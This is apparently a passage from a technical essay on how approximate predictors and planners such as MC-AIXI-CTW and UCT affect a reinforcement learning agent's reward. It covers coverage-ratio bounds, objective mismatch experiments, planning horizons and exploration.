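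For the environment with nine trees of 100 leaves each, B(b) was 0.006 per cycle over the first million cycles. With a horizon of 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the average squared value error to 250 times this, or 1.5. The typical error is then at most 1.2, when the highest possible value is 5. After 100 million cycles, the typical error is at most 0.14.

The theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. Veness and colleagues point out that this includes the agent's own expectimax policy, so the agent's estimate of the value of its own behaviour eventually becomes accurate. Its estimates for the alternatives may still be wrong, because the theorem, like Hutter's convergence result for ξ, concerns only percepts the agent received. The agent that took the safe action S forever never learned that L gives a reward of 1.

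The theorem also assumes that a set of suffix trees represents the true environment exactly. Otherwise the excess log loss of even the best trees can grow in proportion to b, and the value errors need not shrink. In the earlier example, a door opens only if the agent picked up a key 50 cycles ago. A planner whose trees are too shallow to reach back that far assigns the same value to walking to the door with or without the key, however long the agent runs.

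### From log loss to lost reward

Suwandi asks what low log loss implies for decisions when a learned predictor ρ of any kind approximates an ideal mixture ξ. The predictor is trained on fixed-length episodes in which a data-gathering policy β chooses the actions, and its excess log loss over ξ is η bits per episode. The agent then plans with ρ and follows a policy π. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

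The coverage ratio κ<sub>π</sub> links training to deployment. It is the largest factor by which π visits some history and action more often than β did. If both policies reach a history equally often, but β took an action there one time in ten and π always takes it, the ratio is at least 10. If β never took the action, the ratio is infinite.

The excess log loss of an episode is a sum over histories and actions, in which each term is the frequency of a visit multiplied by the expected excess loss there. Replacing β with π raises each frequency by a factor of at most κ<sub>π</sub>, so the excess log loss under π is at most κ<sub>π</sub>η. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the error in the policy's value V:

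$$\bigl|V^{\pi}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\rho}\bigr|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\kappa_\pi\,\eta}$$

Let π* be the best policy under ξ and π̂ the policy that the planner selects using ρ. The planning error ζ is the most by which π̂ can fall short of the best value available under ρ. The reward that the agent loses splits into three differences:

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\xi}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\xi}=\bigl[V^{\pi^*}_{\xi}-V^{\pi^*}_{\rho}\bigr]+\bigl[V^{\pi^*}_{\rho}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\rho}\bigr]+\bigl[V^{\hat\pi}_{\rho}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\xi}\bigr]$$

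The middle bracket is at most ζ, and the other two are prediction errors of the kind just bounded. Therefore

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\xi}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\xi}\;\le\;\zeta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\eta}\,\Bigl(\sqrt{\kappa_{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{\kappa_{\hat\pi}}\Bigr)$$

With η at 0.001 bits and both ratios at 2, the agent's loss from prediction error is at most 0.05. The bound rises to 0.37 when both ratios are 100, and at 1,000 it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the loss.

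A planning error and a prediction error add up to a bound for the whole agent, but this does not give separability in guarantees. The prediction term can't be calculated from the predictor and its training data alone, because the planner selects π̂ and so determines κ<sub>π̂</sub>. Choosing the policy that scores best under ρ favors policies that ρ overrates, and an overestimate can survive training most easily in situations that β rarely reached.

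Where coverage is good, more accurate predictions do lead to better decisions, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, a risky action gives the same reward with probability 0.4, and β takes each action half the time. A model that estimates the risky action's probability as 0.6 has an excess log loss of 0.058 bits, and its planner chooses the risky action, losing 0.1 in expected reward. If the risky action's true probability is 0.49 and the model estimates 0.51, the excess log loss is 0.00058 bits and the planner loses 0.01. Reducing the excess log loss by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the lost reward by only a factor of 10.

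When the best policy is clearly better than the rest, a small enough η can guarantee an optimal choice. For example, Suwandi's bound guarantees one for η below 0.0036 bits if planning is exact, no policy in a finite set has a coverage ratio above 2, and the best policy's value exceeds the next best by 0.1.

A single untried action makes the coverage ratio infinite, even if the agent would almost never take it. Suwandi therefore gives a second bound, in which the designer picks a tolerable ratio c. Let δ be the probability that π, at some point in an episode, reaches a history and action that it visits more than c times as often as β did. The error in the policy's value is then at most

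$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

With δ = 0.01, c = 2 and η = 0.001 bits, that is 0.036. He shows by example that neither term can be dropped.

### Accurate models that lose reward

In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent makes a single choice between a safe action, which pays 1 with probability 1/2, and an exploratory one, which pays 1 with probability 9/10. The model is right about the safe action but gives the exploratory one only a 1/10 chance of paying. Because the data-gathering policy always took the safe action, the model makes no errors on its training distribution, and η is exactly 0. The planner therefore takes the safe action and loses 2/5 in expected reward. The coverage ratio is 1, the best possible, for the policy the planner selects and infinite for the one it rejects.

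Another example involves an optimistic error. The agent takes ten binary actions, receives no information along the way, and gets a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. After every sequence but one, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2, and the model knows this. After ten 0s, the true probability is 1/4 but the model gives 3/4. A data-gathering policy that tosses a fair coin for each action produces ten 0s once in 1,024 episodes. When it does, the model's expected excess loss is ½ log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 0.79 bits, so

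$$\eta=\frac{1}{1024}\cdot\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx 0.00077\ \text{bits.}$$

An exact planner compares all 1,024 sequences, chooses the one the model overrates, and loses 1/4. With twenty actions instead of ten, η drops below a millionth of a bit, but the loss is still 1/4.

A worse planner would do better here. If it compared only 100 sequences drawn at random, it would miss the ten 0s more than 90% of the time and choose a sequence worth 1/2. Its planning error ζ would then be 1/4, because the model assigns 3/4 to the sequence it missed, but it would lose no reward. The bound adds ζ to the prediction error because it has to cover the worst case, but here the planning error prevents the loss that the prediction error would otherwise cause.

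### Rare environments and rare actions

These bounds compare the agent with an ideal planner that uses ξ, and they average over the environments in the mixture. In one particular environment the predictor can do much worse, because an environment that the prior makes improbable contributes little to η. For infinitely many computable environments μ in a single universal mixture, Suwandi shows that the squared prediction error of ρ can exceed that of ξ by an amount of order

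$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Up to constants, this matches his upper bound on the same error.

His construction uses an environment that outputs a long, incompressible string and then zeros forever. Once the string is complete, the deployed policy switches to an action r, while the data-gathering policy does so with probability ε. The predictor ρ agrees with ξ except that after the string and r it assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. Training reaches those predictions with probability of about ε2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and each one adds at most one bit of excess loss. If K(μ) is 20, ε is 0.1 and η is 0.001 bits, ρ can keep assigning equal probabilities for about 10,000 cycles, ignoring constants. Over those cycles, ξ could have assigned increasing probability to zero.

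The two kinds of rarity multiply only if the history already identifies the agent's environment. When all the environments look alike up to the moment of prediction, the factor 2<sup>K(μ)</sup> disappears and only κ remains.

The result concerns prediction error, which lowers reward only if it changes a choice. Computability alone does not remove the penalty, because for any finite horizon a table of fractions can replace ρ and the penalty keeps the same order. (The diagonal argument is a separate obstacle, which concerns one fixed predictor over all horizons.) The table is built to fail in one environment, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like it. Suwandi lists as an open problem whether limits on running time, predictor size or the learning procedure would change the worst case.

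### Prediction error and control in experiments

Model-based reinforcement learning trains a model of the environment from experience and uses it to choose actions. Researchers in this field met the same difficulty in practice and called it *objective mismatch*. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated two-legged runner called the half cheetah. They compared each model's log likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed, with the reward a planner earned using that model. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states. The coverage ratio may explain the difference, because expert data resemble the states a successful planner will visit.

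They also searched for a model with a good likelihood but a low reward. Starting from a cart model with a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on validation data rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except for a spike at one time step. This shows that such models lie close to good ones, but not that training often finds them. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the work that followed and still described predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of actions.

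This is partly because a planner ignores much of what a model predicts. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect what the agent should do. The researchers built 48 models by adding controlled amounts of noise to the true rules, trained seven more from data, and gave all 55 the same kind of planner. Across these models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% reached the goal in 97% and 37% of episodes.

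These correlations come mostly from the constructed models, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained ones. The direct comparison at equal error is more convincing, as is a further test in which the task changed. The grid includes a color bit that is irrelevant in the original task, and a model that predicted it badly still succeeded 97% of the time. In a new task, the color bit indicated which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard, and the same model's success rate dropped to 82%. One bit of excess log loss counts the same whether it comes from an irrelevant detail or from the reward.

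Errors can also cancel when a planner compares actions. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5. A planner whose model overrates both by 0.3 still picks the better one, while a planner whose model estimates them at 0.53 and 0.57 picks the worse one, even though its model's errors are much smaller. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured this effect in four families of neural world models on four simulated control tasks. From each of 256 starting states per task, they ran 300 candidate action sequences and split the prediction error into a part common to all the candidates and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differing part ranked the candidates better than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.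 In a separate study with a fifth model, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, followed one model, LeWorldModel, through further training. On a task of pushing a block to a target, the first pass over the data reduced one-step prediction error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes the error kept falling in all three training runs, but across the 15 saved versions its correlation with success was −0.010. The task still left room for improvement, because success from starting positions that were rare in the data rose from 80% to 89% in the first pass and then did not improve. In a navigation task, success fell by 0.7 percentage points when the error was cut by 93%.

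Cheung and He acknowledge that 50 test runs per evaluation cannot detect differences below about 4 to 7 points. The later versions also differed in error by only about 15%, so a modest benefit could have been missed. That explanation is less plausible for the navigation task, where error fell by 93%.

The models in these last two studies predict their own internal representation of the next image, which weakens the comparison with CTW. Such a model can lower its error by making the representation easier to predict. Min and colleagues report an extreme case in which a representation collapsed, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, and success dropped on every task. CTW cannot do this because it must predict the actual bits of each percept. Lambert and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured error on actual states, so their results are more directly relevant to the accuracy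 premise.

Language-model agents show a similar gap, although there prediction is used for training. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compares agents trained on correct next observations with agents trained on mismatched ones. In three settings, training on mismatched observations reduced prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but changed first-attempt success by only 0.51 to 2.75 percentage points.

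### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Errors can compound during planning because the planner feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so a mistake in one simulated cycle becomes part of the history for the next. If a model has a 2% chance of going wrong in each cycle and never recovers, it will go wrong in 18% of ten-cycle simulations and 64% of fifty-cycle ones.

Log loss limits this growth as long as the planner simulates the same actions that produced the data. The log loss of a long forecast is the sum of the log losses of its cycles, measured along real histories. If the excess log loss is 0.001 bits per cycle, the predicted probability of any event is off by at most 0.04 over the next five cycles and at most 0.13 over the next fifty, since the bound grows with the square root of the number of cycles. Planning requires trying other actions, for which the bound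 no longer holds, and the simulated history may then move further from the data with each cycle.

In the grid experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed and had the planner search one, two or four steps ahead. Noise on the irrelevant numbers did no harm at any depth, while noise on the relevant ones did more harm the deeper the search. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes compounding error and objective mismatch as intertwined because a long forecast suffers most when the model fails to preserve what matters for decisions.

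One-step accuracy can rank models wrongly for planning toward distant goals. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of LeWorldModel on the navigation task, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three at long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much context they used, which may account for the result. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the problem to the planner's objective rather than to compounding prediction errors. In its tests, success fell from 94.0% for goals 25 steps away to 26.0% for goals 100 steps away, and it concludes that the gap can be closed without improving the model. If that is right, the best predictor depended on what the planner was optimising, which is a failure of separability in design.

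### Whether acting corrects the model

Suwandi's bounds assume the model stays fixed once the agent starts to plan. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps learning, and when it acts on an optimistic error, it gathers the data that correct it. In the example with ten actions, suppose the predictor's estimate of 3/4 has the same weight as three successes in four trials. The agent plays the ten 0s and succeeds only a quarter of the time. At that rate, the estimate drops below 1/2 after about five attempts, and the agent stops playing them. Its total lifetime loss is about 1.25 in expected reward.

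The coverage ratio shows the same effect. Suwandi proves that if a fraction γ of the training episodes follow some policy throughout, that policy's ratio is at most 1/γ. If a tenth of the episodes consisted of ten 0s, the ratio would fall from 1,024 to about 10, and the same mistake would add 0.08 bits to the log loss instead of 0.0008, which a designer could notice.

The correction takes longer if the model has many such errors, because the planner moves from one overrated sequence to the next. Correcting a hundred errors would take about 500 episodes if the predictor learned about each sequence separately. A predictor that generalises between sequences could correct many errors at once, but it could also spread a new error to just as many sequences.

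New experience seems essential here, because repeating old records cannot show what an untried action would have done. Cheung and He tried to improve coverage by resampling their existing data, which raised the share drawn from sparsely covered positions from 27% to 44%. Success from those positions rose by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 6.0, so the experiment detected no benefit but could not exclude a moderate one.

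Pessimistic errors do not correct themselves in this way. The agent that wrongly believes the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 only a tenth of the time has no reason to take it, and goes on losing 2/5 per decision. Wang and colleagues produced such an error by ordinary training on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model predicted a value of only 0.19 for carrying it, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore predicted that every route through the door would fail, and the agent circled in the first room, with a success rate of 0%. The model's total error was no higher than that of constructed models that succeeded 97% of the time.

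Even for optimistic errors, the reply holds only if the agent can recover from the mistake. Suppose an agent that will live for 1,000 cycles can pull a lever only in its first cycle. Pulling it leads permanently to Hutter's heaven, with a reward of 1 per cycle, or to his hell, with a reward of 0. Leaving it alone gives 0.5 per cycle. The model assigns heaven a probability of 0.9, but the true probability is 0.1. The planner calculates an expected total reward of 900 for pulling the lever and 500 for leaving it alone, so it pulls, although the true expected total from pulling is 100.

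The agent most likely arrives in hell. Its predictor has a log loss of 3.3 bits on this surprise but learns from it at once and can then predict the endless zeros perfectly, so its average loss over the agent's whole life is 0.0033 bits per cycle. This excellent prediction doesn't help the agent, because no decision matters in hell. If the lever were available again every cycle, the agent would lose only a few cycles' reward from the same error.

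This is why the average-reward result of Veness and colleagues, Theorem 3, requires ergodic environments, where the agent can recover from any mistake. Suwandi cites a similar 2016 result by Jan Leike and colleagues for an agent that draws an environment from its posterior and acts for a time as if it were the true one. The agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than its lifetime if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is suitable. Suwandi has not yet combined such results with his own bounds. Lambert and colleagues met a milder form of the problem. The rewards of their half-cheetah models fell into two clusters, which they linked to an unrecoverable failure in early trials.

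An agent in danger of an irreversible mistake could ask for help before acting. Suwandi considers Golden Handcuffs, a design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen in which the agent hands control to a mentor when the best value it expects falls to a threshold. Returns there range from −L to 1, so that the agent takes possible disasters seriously. An agent with an approximate predictor makes the same decision as the ideal one if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than

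$$(L+1)\,b+\zeta$$

where b bounds the value error of every policy under consideration, on a scale from 0 to 1. With L = 9, b = 0.05 and exact planning, the margin is 0.5. Raising the threshold by (L + 1)b ensures that the agent defers whenever the ideal one would, at the price of asking for help more often.

Deferring at the right moments does not make the agent's other actions safe. In Suwandi's last example, two environments, A and B, are equally likely. The first action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the second does the opposite. The actions have equal expected reward under the ideal model, so the ideal planner takes the first by convention. If a learned model overestimates the second action's value by any amount, its planner takes that action instead. Both planners calculate an expected reward of at least 1/2, so with a threshold of 0 neither calls the mentor. If a reward of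 0 stands for an irreversible failure, the learned agent is certain to fail in A, where the ideal one is certain to succeed, even though the learned model's excess log loss can be arbitrarily close to zero.

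## How search, planning horizon and exploration depend on the model

The search premise is that, for any fixed predictor, more search gives better decisions. The earlier example is an exception, because an exact planner found the one sequence its model overrated, while a planner that compared only 100 sequences usually missed it. Suwandi designed that example to make the search fail. Veness and colleagues' experiments with MC-AIXI-CTW measure how much search helps when the agent has learned its model from ordinary experience.

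### The MC-AIXI-CTW experiments

Veness and colleagues tested their agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman. The agent built its model while taking many random actions. At several points, they switched off the random actions, ran the agent for 5,000 cycles and recorded its average reward per cycle. They could change the number of simulations in these evaluations without changing the agent's experience, so the results show whether it needed more data or more search.

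In the one-dimensional maze and the 4 × 4 grid, every observation is the same, so the agent has to infer its position from its moves and rewards. In the cheese maze it sees only the walls around it, and several cells look alike. Extended Tiger adds a chair to Tiger and raises the value of the gold from 10 to 30. The agent learns where the tiger is only if it listens while seated, but it has to stand up before opening a door. In the other problems, the agent plays noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors or three-card Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent.

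The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal performance. The last two columns give its average reward per cycle with ρUCT and with one-step rollouts, a simpler planner.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | ρUCT | One-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
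| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Search was the main limit in Tiger, where 25,000 cycles of experience were enough but each decision took 25,000 simulations. In Kuhn poker the limit was data, because the agent needed 5 million cycles to learn a good enough model but only 250 simulations per decision, looking two cycles ahead. Even the best player gains an average of only 1/18 of a chip per round against the agent's opponent, so the agent has to learn small differences in value despite the luck of the cards.

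Pacman is much harder, with about 10<sup>60</sup> underlying states. The agent sees nearby walls, any ghosts and food in its line of sight, and a rough signal of how close the nearest food is. Veness and colleagues evaluated models with up to 250,000 cycles of experience, using 500 to 5,000 simulations per decision. Performance improved with more experience and with more simulations. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. Its horizon of four cycles may explain this, since all plans seem equally good when the agent can't reach anything of value within that horizon.

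### Replacing the tree search

A one-step rollout planner chooses every action in its simulations at random, then takes whichever opening action had the highest average reward. It builds no tree, so it doesn't plan how to use the information an action would provide. Veness and colleagues gave it the same predictor, experience, horizon and number of simulations as the tree-search planner.

One-step rollouts never earned a higher average reward than ρUCT. The difference was at most 0.03 on six of the eight problems and at most 0.05 on rock-paper-scissors, but on Extended Tiger the average reward was 3.97 with ρUCT and −0.97 with one-step rollouts.

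The rules of the two Tiger problems suggest why. In Tiger, a door chosen at random hides the tiger half the time, whatever the agent has heard. The random part of a simulation therefore has the same expected reward after any first action, so the planner in effect compares immediate rewards. Listening has a reward of −1. Opening a door that hides the gold with probability p has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is better than −1 once p exceeds 0.9. Each report is correct 85% of the time, so the planner listens until one door has two more reports in its favor than the other, when p is 0.97, and then opens it. This happens to be the best rule of its kind, and it yields about 1.08 per cycle in the long run, close to both measured scores.

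In Extended Tiger, standing up is useful only if the agent then opens the right door. Opening a door at random yields an average reward of (30 − 100)/2 = −35, so a planner that assumes it will act at random after standing up rates staying seated higher. The measured −0.97 is very close to the −1 per cycle an agent would get by listening forever.

A smaller effect of the same kind occurs in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it. An agent can play scissors whenever the opponent's move is unpredictable. It loses to rock a third of the time, but after each such loss it is certain to win the next round with paper, so it averages 0.25 per round. One-step rollouts assign no value to this sacrifice, because random play in the next round would gain nothing from knowing that rock is coming.

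The randomness of rollouts also helps explain why Tiger takes so many simulations. The reward of one random cycle has a standard deviation of about 50, so the total reward of the four random cycles at the end of each simulation has a standard deviation of about 100. After a single report, the expected reward of listening is only 5.5 higher than that of opening the more likely door. If one-step rollouts divide the simulations equally among the three actions, the standard error of that difference is about 11 with 500 simulations and about 1.6 with 25,000. ρUCT gradually concentrates on better actions, but its early rollouts are just as noisy.

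These results are consistent with the search premise. They are weaker evidence for separability in design, which requires planners to rank the same way with every predictor. Veness and colleagues compared the two planners with only one predictor, after the agent had enough experience to perform near-optimally. The planners might have ranked differently with a poor model or a different kind of model.

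Most of the differences are also too small to interpret. In Tiger, an average over 5,000 cycles has a standard error of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. Veness and colleagues attribute the similar scores to their modest set of problems, in which an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. We can't tell from eight such problems how often a harder one would resemble Extended Tiger.

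### Planning horizon and model accuracy

More search often means a longer planning horizon. If the model was learned from little data, a longer horizon can lead to worse decisions even when the planning is exact. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as a form of overfitting.

Suppose an agent knows that one action gives an immediate reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5. Each action then leads with probability 1/2 to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per cycle, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives 0. The agent estimates these probabilities from 100 trials of each action. With a horizon of 1, it ignores the estimates and correctly takes the first action. With a horizon of m, it multiplies the difference between the two estimates by m − 1, so chance errors have more effect the further ahead it looks.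 It picks the wrong action about 7% of the time with a horizon of 2, and about 42% of the time with a horizon of 11. With 10,000 trials of each action, the error rate at a horizon of 11 drops to 8%.

A short horizon has a drawback too. If the second action really did lead to the good state more often, an agent with a horizon of 1 would ignore this.

Jiang and colleagues study the trade-off in Markov decision processes. A discount factor γ gives a reward k cycles ahead the weight γ<sup>k</sup>, which amounts to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles. The problem specifies a factor γ<sub>eval</sub> for judging the agent, but the planner may use a smaller γ. Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and consider the set of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, this set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming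 no ties). The set never shrinks as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it contains at least |A|<sup>|S|−2</sup> policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner that chooses among more policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of chance variation in the data.

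Let n be the number of observed outcomes for each action in each state, R<sub>max</sub> the highest reward, and |Π<sub>γ</sub>| the number of policies in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value the agent loses is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\mathrm{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

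The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which is zero when γ equals γ<sub>eval</sub>. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It increases with γ and decreases with n, so a longer horizon becomes better with more data.

The bound is too loose for setting a horizon in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is smallest near γ = 0.965, where it is still about 85 out of a possible loss of 100. This calculation counts all 1,024 policies.

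The effect was nevertheless large in experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes of this size, again with γ<sub>eval</sub> = 0.99. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 random runs of ten steps and then planned exactly. The best γ rose with more data, but its average stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs, which corresponds to a horizon of about three cycles instead of 100.

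A Bayesian agent has some protection against this because expectimax under a mixture ξ allows for uncertainty about the environment, whereas the planner in these experiments treated its estimated model as the truth. If the prior matches how often each environment really occurs, an exact planner can't gain on average from shortening its horizon, because the full-horizon plan has the highest expected reward by definition. But CTW's prior depends on the lengths of tree codes and need not match those frequencies. Shorter horizons may also help because most of MC-AIXI-CTW's test problems involve hidden information. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports results suggesting that short horizons help especially when the agent can't see the full state.

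If the model is accurate and the planning exact, shortening the horizon saves computation but risks a worse plan. Jiang, Singh and Tewari analyse this case in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. When search is limited, however, a short horizon can help even if the model is accurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues gave UCT the exact rules of RockSample, a standard test problem with hidden information, and varied the search depth up to 20. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, they always found the highest reward at an intermediate depth, which increased with the number of simulations. They liken the sampled tree to a model estimated from limited data. Since a slower predictor allows fewer simulations in a given time, the best horizon depends on the predictor's speed as well as its accuracy.

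The data can help choose the horizon. Jiang and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, planning with a model built from two-thirds of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. The selected γ did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each sample size. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that sets a separate horizon for each state, using a learned estimate of how much error the model accumulates around that state. The agent learned more efficiently with this method than with the baselines. In both cases, a designer who changed the predictor would have to set the horizon again.

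### Trees that defeat UCT

Even with a fixed horizon, the number of simulations UCT needs depends on how the model arranges rewards in the tree. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos describe a chain of D steps on which UCT does very badly. At each step the planner can stop or continue. If D is 25, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.96, stopping at the second gives 0.92, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing to the end gives 1.

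Until the search first reaches the end, every path that goes beyond the first step has given less than 0.96. Stopping at once therefore looks best, and the search continues only when the exploration bonus for continuing is large enough. With UCT's logarithmic bonus, visits to the second node grow roughly as the logarithm of visits to the first, visits to the third grow as the logarithm of visits to the second, and so on along the chain. The number of simulations needed to reach the end is therefore a tower of exponentials.

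Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found and repaired an oversight in the original proof. The corrected tower still grows with D but has fewer than the original D − 1 exponentials. It gives no useful bound at depth 4, so the original claim of e<sup>e<sup>e<sup>4</sup></sup></sup> for that depth is now unproven. Even with a larger exploration bonus based on a square root, which does better than UCT's in the worst case, a chain of depth 25 takes at least 2<sup>1024</sup> simulations. Breadth-first search of the whole binary tree would take 2<sup>25</sup> steps, or about 34 million. The different search rule used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, needs at least 10<sup>200</sup> simulations at depth 20 if both actions are initially rated equally promising.

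Exhaustive search therefore beats UCT on this chain, but UCT has done well in Go, where the tree is far too large to search exhaustively. So which planner is better can depend on the model it searches.

Coquelin and Munos propose safer search rules, but each has drawbacks. One increases the exploration bonus near the root by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. This prevents the worst failures, but the search samples both actions almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, even if all rewards are zero in one branch and one in the other. Another abandons poor branches early, on the assumption that neighbouring leaves have similar rewards. A designer has to know how smoothly rewards vary across the model's tree to choose between them.

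Practical problems may rarely resemble the chain. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case results of this kind don't explain why UCT succeeds in Go with a limited number of simulations. Orseau and Munos say that their bounds don't cover algorithms that avoid revisiting finished paths in a deterministic tree, and their analysis leaves out random environments. MC-AIXI-CTW performed close to optimally on all eight small problems with horizons of 2 to 12 cycles. Extended Tiger does have a little of the chain's structure, because standing up looks bad until the search reaches the reward for opening the right door.

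### Rollouts that imitate the planner

A rollout would give a better estimate if its actions resembled those the agent will take. In preliminary experiments, Veness and colleagues used a method based on CTW to predict ρUCT's choices, and drew the rollout actions from these predictions. They tested this in the cheese maze with 100 and 500 simulations per decision, and concluded that even a simple scheme can improve the search significantly. They found similar results on other problems.

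Extended Tiger shows how much a better rollout could matter. When the agent is standing and 97% sure where the gold is, opening a random door still has an expected reward of −35. If the rollout picks the likelier door nine times out of ten, the expected reward rises to about 14, and standing up begins to look worthwhile.

The search uses the learned rollout policy only to select simulated actions, so the policy doesn't affect the weights of the candidate environments, unlike action predictions in the environment model. It also doesn't change what ρUCT converges to.

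When the planner runs few simulations, the quality of its decisions depends on how well the predictor can imitate it, which the predictor learns from the planner's earlier decisions. The access premise allows the planner only percept probabilities, but here it also needs predictions of its own actions. Two predictors with the same log loss on percepts could give quite different rollouts.

### Exploration with a short horizon

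AIXI explores without a separate rule because Bayesian updating and a long horizon together make knowledge valuable, as in the example with actions L, R and S. MC-AIXI-CTW also uses Bayesian updating, but its horizon is much shorter than its lifetime.

Suppose pressing a button lowers the current reward by 0.5 and has a 1% chance of raising the reward by 1 in every later cycle. With a horizon of m cycles, pressing it is worthwhile only if 0.01(m − 1) is greater than 0.5, so the horizon must be longer than 51 cycles. An agent with a horizon of 12 would never press the button, even if it were going to run for a million cycles.

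Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions during the learning phase. The probability of a random action started between 0.9 and 0.9999, depending on the problem, and declined by a fixed proportion each cycle. In the one-dimensional maze, it declined so fast that the agent would take only about 90 random actions in total. In Extended Tiger, it declined much more slowly, and about 39,000 of the first 50,000 actions were random.

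The best amount of forced exploration depends on both the predictor and the planner. A predictor that needs more data requires more exploration, while a planner with a longer horizon needs less forced exploration because it can do more of the exploring itself. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the full Bayesian solution is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small. They note that principled alternatives exist for Markov decision processes, but it was unclear when they wrote whether the same was possible for Bayesian agents that plan over whole histories.

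Random actions give the agent data about alternatives it would otherwise never try and improve its coverage ratio, but they explore long sequences poorly. With four possible actions, a random agent needs an average of 256 attempts to produce a particular sequence of four actions. For a sequence of twelve, the horizon in the 4 × 4 grid, it needs about 17 million.

Even exact planning over a full lifetime may not produce enough exploration. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make a Bayesian agent such as AIXI behave very badly. For example, suppose the agent's current policy yields a reward of 0.1 per cycle. The prior gives 5% weight to an environment in which any departure from that policy leads to a reward of 1 per cycle forever, and 95% to one in which it leads to 0 forever. Departing has an expected reward of 0.05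 per cycle, so the agent never departs. Both environments predict the same percepts under the current policy, so their weights never change. A better planner would not help, because the prior is what prevents the agent from exploring.

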